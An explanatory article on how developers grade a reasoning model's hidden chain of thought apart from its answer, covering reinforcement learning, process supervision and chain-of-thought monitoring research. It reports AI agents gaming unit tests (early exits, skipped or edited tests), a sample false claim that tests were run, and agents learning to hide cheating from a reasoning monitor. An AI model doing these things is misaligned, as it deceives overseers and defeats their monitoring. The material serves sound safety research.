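# Grading a model's hidden reasoning separately from its public answer

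## Hidden reasoning and how training rewards it

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. This working is called the chain of thought. It is also called hidden reasoning, because users of commercial products usually see a summary of it or nothing at all. Users do receive the public answer, which can be a message, a piece of code, or an action such as a command sent to a computer. Developers shape both texts through reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores what the model produces and an algorithm makes high-scoring text more likely. Grading the hidden reasoning separately means treating the two texts differently during scoring. A developer might leave the reasoning unscored, score it by a separate standard, or have a second model write the answer. Developers hope that only the answer will then be under pressure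 to look good, so that the reasoning remains useful evidence of what the model is doing.

### What the model writes, and who reads it

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Users could get earlier models to show some of their working by adding "think step by step" to a request. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by about forty researchers from AI companies, universities and safety institutes, use the term "reasoning model" only for systems whose developers explicitly trained them to reason at length before they act or answer. This written reasoning, called the chain of thought, serves as working memory. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, each token passes through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through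 the text already written. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought.

In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summarised reasoning uses Euclid's algorithm (1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0) to reach 21, and the public answer then explains the method. Harder problems take far more reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a similar guide, puts the length at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Raw reasoning also tends to be messier than the summaries suggest. In a trace that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model breaks off in the middle of some algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts the problem again.

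Access to the raw reasoning text has narrowed. In April 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) said anyone could read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning alongside its answer. According to Anthropic's current guide, its models return either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on newer models, and no setting returns the original text. OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens and provides summaries on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same kind of summary. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can still read everything it writes, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) advises companies that build on its open model to keep the raw text from end users, because it may contain harmful material or reveal the company's own instructions to the model.

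Developers also worry that competitors would train their own models on the traces. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, accept these reasons and argue for access limited to qualified outsiders. This has some precedent. Developers who took part in a pilot risk assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave it raw chains of thought under agreed terms. Summaries are a poor substitute. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, point out that a summariser may cut the hedging and backtracking that an overseer needs, and may add coherence the original lacked.

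"Hidden" here means hidden from the user. The developer has the full text and can search it, run an automated monitor over it, or pass it to whatever scores the model in training. Whether the reasoning is graded doesn't depend on whether anyone outside the company reads it.

### One step of training

In a single step of reinforcement learning, the model receives a prompt x and writes its hidden reasoning c, then its public answer y. A grader looks at some or all of x, c and y and returns a number R, the reward. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine which token it is likely to write next, so that attempts with a high R become more probable.

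In DeepSeek's account of training R1-Zero, the prompt asked for reasoning between one pair of tags and an answer between another. At each step, the model made sixteen attempts at each of 32 questions. A program compared final answers to mathematics questions with the known solutions and ran code against test cases. It also gave credit for using the tags correctly, but put no constraint on what the reasoning contained. The algorithm then took each attempt's reward, subtracted the average for that question's sixteen attempts, and divided by their standard deviation. If four attempts are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the right ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the right ones more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely. After 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics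 competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A short derivation shows what this does to the reasoning. Let p(c | x) be the probability that the model writes reasoning c after prompt x, and p(y | x, c) the probability that it writes answer y after both. The probability of the whole attempt is the product of the two, so its logarithm is a sum. Training aims to raise J, the expected reward. The gradient of J, written ∇J, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. Because the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, ∇J works out as an average, E, over the model's own attempts:

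∇J = E[ R × ∇( log p(c | x) + log p(y | x, c) ) ]

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, give the formula in this two-part form for a reward R that depends only on the answer y. Hiding the reasoning c from the grader only removes c from the calculation of R. R still multiplies both terms, including the gradient of log p(c | x), so reasoning that comes before a high-scoring answer becomes more likely whether or not anyone reads it.

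Over many attempts, a piece of reasoning earns the average score of the answers that follow it. If one approach to a problem leads to the right answer 80% of the time and another 30%, their effective rewards are 0.8 and 0.3, even though the grader has examined neither approach. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes training as a search for the chains of thought most useful for reaching a highly rewarded answer.

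In practice, developers subtract a baseline from R, as DeepSeek did with its group average. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) uses the average reward of the other attempts at the same prompt. This kind of baseline makes the update less noisy without changing its expected direction. It also gives below-average attempts a negative weight, so training makes their reasoning less likely.

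*RREDCoT* (2026), which proposes a way to divide the reward among segments of the reasoning, notes that writing one more thought earns no immediate reward. The only reward comes at the end, sometimes thousands of tokens later. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a case of credit assignment, the old problem of working out which of many actions earned a delayed reward. In the basic formula, every token of a successful attempt gets the same multiplier, whether it belongs to a decisive insight or an idle remark. The difference emerges only over many attempts, because the insight keeps appearing in successful ones while the remark appears in any of them. Training therefore reinforces any habit of reasoning that reliably accompanies high scores, whatever the reason for the association.

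Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an output. Training shapes both through their contribution to a good answer, without grading either directly, so both may contain things that the grader would penalise in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited because one set of weights usually writes both the reasoning c and the answer y, so an update that makes answers more agreeable may also change the style of the reasoning. Any change in the hidden reasoning that comes from rewards computed on the answer alone is called spillover, and researchers have since looked for it in experiments.

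### Impressing the grader

The grader is the person, program or model whose score becomes R. A few lines of code can grade a sum with a known result. No such check exists for advice, essays and most everyday requests, so developers commonly use a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness grader on 66,000 pairs of responses, with another language model judging each pair. All graders measure something close to what the developer wants, and the training algorithm has access only to that measurement.

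Impressing a grader means raising the score without doing the task any better. Suppose a model asked to fix a bug changes two lines and reports, "I fixed the bug and ran the full test suite; everything passes," when it ran no tests. A grader who reads only the report might give the repair six points out of ten without that sentence and eight with it, even though the code is the same. The extra two points enter the formula as R and make both the false sentence and the reasoning that led to it more likely next time. If c contained a plan to claim untested code as tested, the update reinforces that plan even if the grader didn't know about it.

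A grader who runs the tests gives no reward for the sentence, which is a good reason to check results wherever a developer can. But a model may still learn to write code that passes those tests and fails elsewhere. Researchers call exploiting such flaws reward hacking. To avoid it, DeepSeek didn't use learned reward models for its mathematics and programming tasks. It did use them in the last stage of training R1, but limited the preference-based rewards to the final 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

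### Readable, faithful, monitorable, pleasant

Discussions of hidden reasoning often run together four properties that come apart in practice.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility, meaning whether a person can follow the reasoning, from 0 to 4. It separates legibility from the quality and completeness of the reasoning, so a trace that contains every step can get full marks for completeness but 0 for legibility if it is in a language the reader doesn't know. R1-Zero's reasoning was sometimes hard to read because it mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language and accepted a slight loss of performance.

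Faithfulness is how closely the written reasoning matches the process that produced the answer. Under Li and colleagues' demanding test, a step is faithful only if the model's internal activations encode what the step says and that encoding helps cause the output. A trace fails if the model had in effect settled on its answer beforehand and the text justifies it afterwards. It may also fail if the model needs the extra tokens to compute the answer but the words don't describe that computation.

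Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can predict properties of the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. The reader, or monitor, may be a person or another model. Unlike a grader's verdict, a monitor's need not feed back into training. OpenAI stresses that monitorability depends on both the monitor and the model, because a better monitor can extract more from the same text and some models write text that reveals less to any monitor. Monitorability can also fall from one model to the next, as OpenAI acknowledged with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

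Pleasant-looking reasoning is reasoning a reader would approve of because it is orderly, modest and well-intentioned. It is the worst of the four as a guide to what the model did, and a careless grader of reasoning is likely to reward it. The invented lines below could each precede the same false report that the tests had passed.

| Hidden reasoning | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| "Running the tests takes too long. I'll say they passed." | Readable; a monitor can predict the false report | Pleasant appearance |
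| "The user deserves a careful, honest account of this fix." | Readable and pleasant | Monitorability, since nothing points to the false report |
| "没跑测试, just say 通过了." | Monitorable for someone who knows Chinese | Readability for someone who knows only English |
| "The test server is down, so I'll say they passed," when the server had no bearing on what the model did | Readable; a monitor can predict the false report | Faithfulness, since the stated cause is wrong |

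As the last row suggests, a trace can help a monitor even if it is incomplete or inaccurate. Korbak and colleagues similarly note that models caught exploiting a flaw have written things as plain as "Let's hack", which a monitor can act on whatever else the trace leaves out.

Li and colleagues tested two of these distinctions on real models. In one study, a model answered factual questions with and without a hint attributed to an authority. A monitor could identify which answers had changed, but so could a simple rule based only on the final answer. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor's success therefore did not establish whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

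In the other study, a model looked for security flaws in code. Erasing one internal pattern linked to its stated reasoning changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns. This is modest evidence that the reasoning was connected to the answer. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, given the code, the reasoning and a reference answer. The jury's judgments matched the human labels 42% of the time, while always guessing the most common label would have matched 53% of the time.

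One analysis claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory when copying it. The jury accepted this unanimously, but two human reviewers rejected it. In C, a null character marks the end of a text, and the function that measures the text stops at the same null as the functions that copy it, so the program reserved enough memory. The analysis was fluent and technical, and the monitor missed the error even with the answer key.

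## Ways of grading the reasoning and the answer

A grader that reads hidden reasoning does much the same job as the jury that accepted the null-character analysis, but the grader's mistakes feed back into training. Developers can limit this risk by restricting what the grader reads, changing what it looks for, or using separate models for the reasoning and the answer.

| Option | What the grader sees | Which text the reward shapes | What developers hope to prevent |
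|---|---|---|---|
| One grade for everything | Reasoning and answer together | Both | Harmful or poor content anywhere in the output |
| Step-by-step grading of the reasoning (process supervision) | Each step in turn | The steps, including the one that states the answer | Right answers that rest on wrong or unacceptable reasoning |
| Answer-only grading | The public answer | The answer, and the reasoning that led to it | Reasoning that the model writes to look good |
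| A different standard for each part | Reasoning under one set of criteria, answer under another | Both, with different pressures | Demands suited to the answer, such as polish, spreading to the reasoning |
| A different model for each part | Each model's own text | Only the text of the model that receives the reward | Pressure on the answer reaching the reasoning through shared weights |

### Which text a reward reaches

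When a grader gives one grade to the whole output, the reward R depends on both the reasoning c and the answer y. If the grader instead applies a different standard to each part, the reward is the sum R = R_c + R_y, where R_c scores the reasoning and R_y scores the answer.

In this sum, a grade on the reasoning reinforces only the reasoning, whereas a grade on the answer, as the earlier derivation showed, reinforces both. Suppose a chain of thought gets an R_c of 0.5 for keeping to one language. Every answer that could follow it gets the same extra 0.5, so training doesn't favor any of them over the others. The product R_c × ∇log p(y | x, c) averages to zero because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1 and can't all rise together. The difference is less sharp in practice when the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer.

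The two-model split, known as Mind and Face (formerly Shoggoth and Face), uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer. A developer can then train the first model on the reasoning reward, R_c, and the second on the answer reward, R_y. The answer model may learn tact or salesmanship without changing the reasoning model's weights. The developer still needs an R_c that rewards useful thinking, because R_y no longer trains the reasoning model.

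### Rewarding an approved process

Process supervision is older than hidden reasoning. In 2022, models usually wrote their working as part of the answer, and researchers wanted to know whether to reward the working or just the result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) compared the two on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems with whole-number answers.

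For the purest outcome-based method, the team at DeepMind showed a 70-billion-parameter model five worked examples, had it write solutions to the training problems, and trained it on those that ended in the right number. For the purest process-based method, they trained the same base model to imitate complete solutions written by people. Each model then attempted every test problem 96 times and gave its most common answer. The outcome-based model got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and the process-based model got 22.3% wrong.

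The two models differed more in their reasoning than in their final answers. Human annotators checked solutions that reached the correct number and found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-based model's solutions and 11.4% of the process-based model's. These figures are uncertain. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to object to a solution, and 31.7% if one objection were enough. One problem involved a man who goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time, which makes six masks a day. To find the total for two days, the outcome-based model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two. The result, 12, is correct, so a grader that checks only the final number would give the solution full marks.

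Uesato and colleagues also trained two reward models to score solutions step by step. One was trained on 1,560 solutions in which annotators had marked the first major mistake. The other was trained only on whether each solution's final answer was correct, yet its scores for individual steps matched the annotators' labels 85% of the time and labels based on the final answer only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the network than working out the answer. When they used this second model in reinforcement learning instead of checking the final answer directly, the share of correctly answered problems with errors in the working fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

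At least in school arithmetic, a grader could encourage sound steps without step labels. Uesato and colleagues warned against expecting this elsewhere. Bad steps rarely lead to the right number in arithmetic, but manipulating a user may well raise a satisfaction rating.

Their safety argument for process feedback is about such cases. An assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction could raise its score by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead judge each action separately, a later change in their preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it. The assistant could still nudge them, but training would no longer favour it. The arithmetic experiments couldn't test this argument because there was no user to manipulate.

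*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, extended process supervision to harder mathematics problems, with about 800,000 step labels across 75,000 solutions. People labelled each step positive, neutral or negative, and in most of the work they stopped at the first negative one. The researchers mainly gave them solutions that the current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because each contained at least one mistake the reward model had missed.

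The resulting reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with ten steps at 95% each scores about 60%. If one of those steps drops to 10%, the score falls to about 6%.

Lightman and colleagues used the reward model to choose among many attempts by a fixed model, and it chose a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent American science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts to choose from, it chose correctly on 72.9% of problems, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different data, so that comparison is unfair, but process supervision also did better when the researchers trained smaller reward models on identical solutions.

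"Let's Verify Step by Step" also argues that process supervision has a safety advantage because it "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought", whereas outcome supervision uses results as a proxy for good behaviour. Anthropic was similarly hopeful about process-based training at the time, because it expected people to keep understanding a model's steps if the model had to justify each one to them.

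But Lightman and colleagues didn't train a model to reason this way. They used their reward model to choose among finished solutions, and deliberately didn't use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote them. Their experiment is good evidence that step labels produce a better reward model for mathematics, but it didn't test what happens to the reasoning when a model is trained on that reward model's scores. Uesato and colleagues had also cautioned that written steps don't necessarily represent the reasoning inside the network, so a grader could approve a process that the model isn't following.

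Labelling steps by hand is expensive, and later methods are cheaper. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes one, Math-Shepherd, in which a model completes a partial solution several times. The latest step's score is the fraction of completions that reach the known answer, so if six out of eight do, the step scores 0.75. Another method, PRIME, derives its scores for the reasoning from final-answer labels and needs no separate annotation.

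These methods grade the process, but they credit a step because it tends to lead to the right answer, rather than because people have endorsed it. Answer-only grading rewards reasoning on the same basis. A step that no person could follow would still score well if it worked.

*VeriGate* (2026) warns that learned graders of steps are also open to reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in mathematics and programming, both for grading steps and for grading answers. The company also cited the computing needed to retrain such models and the complexity they would add.

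### Judging only the response

Mathematical reasoning has steps that someone can check, but it is much less clear what a correct thought would be for marketing copy or health advice. In *Thinking LLMs* (2024), researchers at Meta, the University of California, Berkeley and New York University avoided this problem by never showing the thoughts to a judge.

The researchers prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to write down its thoughts and then a response. In the main version of the experiment, the thoughts had to include a draft of the response and an evaluation of the draft. The model made eight attempts at each instruction, and a judge model scored only the responses. The researchers then took the highest- and lowest-scoring attempts, with the thoughts restored, and trained the model to favour the better attempt over the worse one. They repeated this for up to four rounds, with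 5,000 new instructions in each.

The team gave mostly practical reasons for this design. They had no judge that could evaluate thoughts, and building one would be difficult because human thoughts are hard to collect and might not suit a language model. Since their goal was better responses, they preferred to optimise those directly. Hiding the thoughts from the user also allowed the model to make mistakes and write rough drafts that would be unwelcome in an answer. They didn't list the concern that a graded model might disguise its thoughts, which later became central to the case for leaving reasoning ungraded.

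At first, thinking made the responses worse. On AlpacaEval, an automated test in which a GPT-4 model compares responses, the original model had a win rate of 24.9% when it answered directly and 17.3% when asked to think first. After training, the thinking model reached 52.5%, compared with 48.4% for a model trained the same way without thoughts. Grading the responses alone was enough to make the thoughts useful. Some judge models give longer responses higher scores, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for length.

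### Teaching the reasoning, then grading the answer

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method that heavily shapes the model's reasoning in one stage and then, by at least one account, hides that reasoning from the grader in the next. OpenAI used the method on its o-series reasoning models, which began with o1.

OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gave a model prompts along with the relevant part of its safety policies and collected the model's reasoning and answers. A reward model with access to the policies filtered these examples. OpenAI removed the policy text from the remaining prompts and trained the model to reproduce the reasoning and answers. Because the examples referred to policies that no longer appeared in the prompt, the model had to learn what the policies said and how to apply them. Finally, OpenAI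 trained the model with reinforcement learning, using scores from the same reward model.

One published example shows the intended result. A user asks in a simple cipher how to take payments that the police can't trace. In its hidden reasoning, o1 decodes the message, notices that the cipher is an attempt to trick it, works through the policy on helping people break the law, and decides to refuse. The public answer is a one-sentence refusal that mentions none of this.

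OpenAI calls the method a combination of process- and outcome-based supervision. The process part is the imitation stage, in which the model learns to copy approved reasoning token by token. This controls the reasoning more tightly than a score could. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, says in a guide to the method that the judge in the reinforcement learning stage saw the prompt and the final response but not the reasoning. OpenAI doesn't specify in its summary what the judge saw. If BlueDot is right, the rewards could change the model's reasoning only through its effect on the answers.

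Calling reasoning "ungraded" can therefore be misleading. A developer can keep the reasoning away from every grader in reinforcement learning but have already decided in the previous stage of training what good reasoning looks like.

### Several standards in one model

DeepSeek combined several options when it trained R1. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, it assigned each general request to either a helpfulness set or a harmlessness set, and the two sets had different graders.

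The helpfulness grader scored only the final summary, the part of the output written for the user, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The harmlessness grader scored the whole output, including the reasoning, because harmful content might appear anywhere in it. DeepSeek trained the harmlessness grader on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe.

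R1's reasoning was therefore not graded directly on requests such as help with an essay, but it was on requests from the safety set, where the model could lose reward for what it wrote in its reasoning as well as for its answer. Grading the reasoning gives some protection to anyone who reads it, which matters for a model with downloadable weights. It also rewards the model for keeping alarming material out of its reasoning, whether or not that material affects the answer.

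DeepSeek gave R1 a separate reward for keeping its reasoning in one language, and added it to the total on every kind of task. If a correct answer to a mathematics problem is worth 1, and we ignore the credit for using the tags properly, a correct answer earns 1.8 in total if 80% of its reasoning is in the intended language and 2 if all of it is. A wrong answer still earns 1 if all of its reasoning is in that language. This reward puts much more pressure on the form of the reasoning than on its content, since a model can switch languages without changing its plan.

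A separate grade can also test whether the reasoning is true. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) proposes a method in which the model first learns to write its reasoning in a fixed structure. A program extracts the model's claims about a set of predefined subtasks and checks each one against rules, a solver or some other source of known facts. Claim k receives a score r_k between 0 and 1, and the reward for the reasoning is their weighted average:

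R_reason = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_K r_K, where the weights w_k add up to 1

If the reasoning makes three equally weighted claims and two are right, it scores about 0.67 regardless of the final answer. No language model acts as judge during training, so fluent prose can't raise the score. The method works only when someone has defined the subtasks in advance and a program can look up the facts, and it doesn't score anything the model writes outside them.

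### What developers say they do now

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company trained these two models, whose weights can be downloaded, without putting direct optimisation pressure on their chains of thought. It did so because its earlier research had found that models penalised for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. OpenAI accepts that reasoning left ungraded in this way may contain invented facts and language that doesn't meet its safety policies.

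This holds the reasoning to a lower standard than the answer, a difference OpenAI described more generally in December 2025. When a user asks an ordinary chat model to think step by step, the working is part of the response and has to be as helpful and harmless as the rest. A reasoning model's chain of thought, by contrast, is meant to be a private space where the model "can think whatever it wants and not be punished", as people can in their own heads. Training can therefore penalise a false or ugly sentence in the answer but let it pass in the reasoning. This doesn't permit the model to mislead the user in its answer.

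The word "direct" in the gpt-oss policy matters because graders can influence reasoning they never see. Korbak and colleagues give the example of people who read a model's reasoning while rating its outputs. The reasoning may sway their ratings, and a reward model trained on those ratings can carry that influence into later training, even if it is given only answers.

They also point out that if a developer searches the reasoning for signs of cheating and repairs the training tasks that allowed it, the cheats that remain after several training runs will be those that don't show up in the reasoning. OpenAI adds that length limits encourage models to reason less, whatever the reasoning contains. A company could truthfully report that its graders saw only answers even while all of these pressures were affecting its models' reasoning.

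OpenAI has been less specific about its newer models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model learned through reinforcement learning to refine its thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes, but its account of training doesn't state whether any grader scored the reasoning. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI lists grading during reinforcement learning among the areas where it made alignment improvements, and describes preserving monitorability as a core goal of its research programme.

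The card is clearer about monitoring. OpenAI strengthened its internal controls to monitor everything the model writes, including its chains of thought. This is compatible with grading only the answer, as long as OpenAI doesn't use the monitor's findings as rewards. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. An outside reader can't tell whether grading contributed to that change without knowing how OpenAI graded the reasoning.

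In a position paper that OpenAI and other laboratories joined, Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Their recommendation leaves each company to choose its own graders, and that choice can change how a single response is graded. Suppose a model spells out in its reasoning how a dangerous request might work, then refuses it. Under the gpt-oss policy, the model is not penalized for the description. DeepSeek's harmlessness grader, which evaluated the reasoning along with the refusal, could have marked the whole response unsafe.

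## The case for leaving hidden reasoning ungraded

Under a policy like the one for gpt-oss, a model can plan something harmful in its reasoning and lose no reward for the plan itself. The case for accepting this rests on four claims:

1. A model that earns reward for text that looks good learns to write text that looks good.
2. If no reward depends on how the reasoning looks, training gives the model no incentive to make it look good.
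3. Hard tasks require written reasoning, so rewarding good answers keeps the reasoning informative.
4. Candid reasoning is worth more to a developer as evidence than as a target for training.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. Ungraded reasoning could still reveal little if the model works out its answer elsewhere, and even candid, detailed reasoning might do more good if used for training than if left ungraded.

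### Training against a monitor

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reports two experiments at OpenAI on coding agents, models that read and edit the files of a software project. The agents earned their reward by passing the project's unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a piece of code does what it should.

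The first experiment took place while OpenAI was training its most advanced model at the time, a relative of o1 and o3-mini. The model learned to collect the reward without doing the work, either by ending the program before all the tests had run or by causing the tests to be skipped. Both methods spread to nearly every training task. The researchers could find them afterwards with a plain text search, which gave them a reliable count to judge their monitors against.

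Both monitors were copies of GPT-4o, which is weaker at programming than the agent, and both had the same instructions to look for cheating. The monitor that read only the agent's actions and final outputs caught 60% of the cheating (40% of the early exits and 80% of the skipped tests). The monitor that also read the hidden reasoning caught 95%. It raised slightly more flags that the text search didn't confirm, but some of those may have been other kinds of cheating. It also flagged the skipped tests before OpenAI's staff noticed them. The cheating fell sharply after the staff repaired the flaws.

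In the second experiment, the researchers trained a less advanced model on tasks they had deliberately left open to a crude cheat. The agent could edit the tests, although its instructions prohibited this. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed every test as edited but failed at least one after the researchers reversed the edits. When only the tests determined the reward, the agent cheated more and more, and its reasoning described the cheating. By the middle of training, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost every case.

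The researchers then put the monitor's verdict into the reward, so an attempt had to pass the tests without setting off the monitor. The pressure in this experiment was weak or strong depending on how long the agent trained against the monitor. Early on, the agent produced more genuine solutions than the unpressured agent and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, undetected cheating began to rise quickly. The pressured agent still cheated less and solved more tasks honestly than the unpressured one, but the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero.

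Suppose sixteen attempts at a task include three honest repairs, four cheats disclosed in the reasoning, one undisclosed cheat, and eight failures. If the reward depends only on the tests, the repairs and all five cheats earn 1. If it also depends on a monitor that reads the reasoning, the disclosed cheats earn 0, while the repairs and the undisclosed cheat still earn 1. Training therefore discourages disclosed cheating but favours honest work and undisclosed cheating equally. Baker and colleagues point out that the resulting mix depends partly on which is easier to learn.

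The experiment made concealment easier because the monitor couldn't see the agent's actions and the cheat was simple. Baker and colleagues expect complicated cheats to be harder to carry out without reasoning about them openly. But the researchers could measure the hidden cheating because they had designed the tasks for that purpose. In ordinary training, a developer would see only that the monitor had stopped flagging cheating, and couldn't tell when to stop. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) therefore recommended against strong pressure on the reasoning of leading models and urged "extreme caution" even with light pressure.

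The result matched earlier speculation. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster cited in thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, said people had speculated since at least 2023 that training away bad thoughts would produce hidden ones.

Google has since found a milder version of the same effect. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, in which Google analyses a small training run that put direct pressure on the reasoning and was not part of any production model. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run after Google stopped showing the reasoning to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That comparison makes it more likely that the pressure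 caused the drop in mentions, though nearly two thirds of the hacks were still mentioned at the end of the first run.

Other findings suggest that reasoning can remain monitorable after some exposure to graders. OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning of several recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considered the evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training can substantially restore monitorability after researchers have damaged it with direct pressure from a monitor. This training rewards reasoning for how much it reveals about the output. So the evidence mainly counts against grading reasoning for how it looks, as a penalty for suspicious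 thoughts does.

### Reasoning as a private space

Why should removing the monitor's verdict from the reward be enough to remove the incentive to hide? Let Q(c) be the average reward of the answers that follow reasoning c, and m(c) the probability that a monitor objects to c. If the developer subtracts a penalty λ for each objection, the average value of that reasoning in training is:

V(c) = Q(c) − λ × m(c)

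Two chains of thought can lead to the same answers but draw objections at different rates, say 90% of the time for a candid one and 10% for a guarded one. Q is the same for both, so the guarded one's expected reward is 0.8λ higher. If λ is zero, their expected rewards are equal and training favours neither.

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that if a company scales up training on outcomes without supervising the process that leads to them, the reasoning has "no direct incentive in training to hide" misaligned ideas or objectives. OpenAI makes the same point informally when it describes a private space where a model isn't punished for "thought crimes".

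According to Pachocki, this is the main reason OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users. Stopping competitors from copying it was a secondary reason. Korbak and colleagues describe how showing users the raw reasoning could backfire. The company would face legal and reputational risks from anything ugly in it, and so would come under pressure to train the model to make its reasoning presentable. They make no recommendation either way, since visible reasoning would also let users report problems. In 2025, OpenAI suggested a compromise in which a separate model would summarise or clean up the text for users.

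When λ is zero, the equation favors neither guarded nor candid reasoning. Habits from earlier training can therefore persist, and OpenAI acknowledges that random noise in the training updates could make the reasoning drift. Pachocki concedes that a model may never write down a bad tendency that it can act on without reasoning.

The word "direct" also allows for spillover, which is the main objection to the private-space account. Even if its hidden reasoning is truly ungraded, a reward-seeking model might wrongly believe a grader is reading it and write for that grader.

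Pachocki adds that, in practice, a model's private reasoning has become harder to separate from its public actions since o1-preview. A model working on a long task now mixes its reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges. A rule against grading the reasoning protects less of it if more of the reasoning moves into messages that someone has to grade.

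### Reasoning a model needs and reasoning it tends to write

Leaving reasoning ungraded doesn't guarantee that it will contain anything useful, but one would expect it to, because training reinforces reasoning that helps produce a high-scoring answer. Baker and colleagues expect such reasoning to be in ordinary language and about the task, because models first learn language from human writing. For example, if an agent writes that a problem looks hard and that it might skip some tests, the network is then more likely to cheat than to make a genuine repair, so writing the plan helps it get the reward.

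Korbak and colleagues distinguish between necessity and propensity, and how far a developer can rely on monitoring a model's hidden reasoning depends on which applies. On some tasks a model fails unless it writes out its reasoning, while on others it only tends to write it out. Similarly, a person might need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, and might also mutter while adding seven and five. Reading the paper is a fairly reliable way to follow the multiplication. The muttering is informative too, but the person can stop and still get the sum right.

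Korbak and colleagues state the stronger case as the "externalized reasoning property". It holds that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand it by default. The architecture supports the first claim. The second is a generalisation about models that learned from human language, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could come to use ordinary words with private meanings.

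They think the need for written reasoning matters for safety because the most serious actions, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer or carrying out prolonged sabotage, probably require long planning. They leave open whether all serious harms do. Even when a model has to write out some of its reasoning, the incriminating part need not appear. A task might require pages of harmless calculation and one bad decision that the network can make without writing it down.

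In OpenAI's second coding experiment, the unpressured agent seems to have announced its cheating out of habit. It probably didn't need to, because deciding to change a test takes very little thought, even though repairing a program can take a great deal. The pressured agent could stop announcing its cheating and still cheat. The experiment is much weaker evidence about a scheme that the agent could carry out only by writing it down. Korbak and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much of the monitorability seen in practice comes from need and how much from habit.

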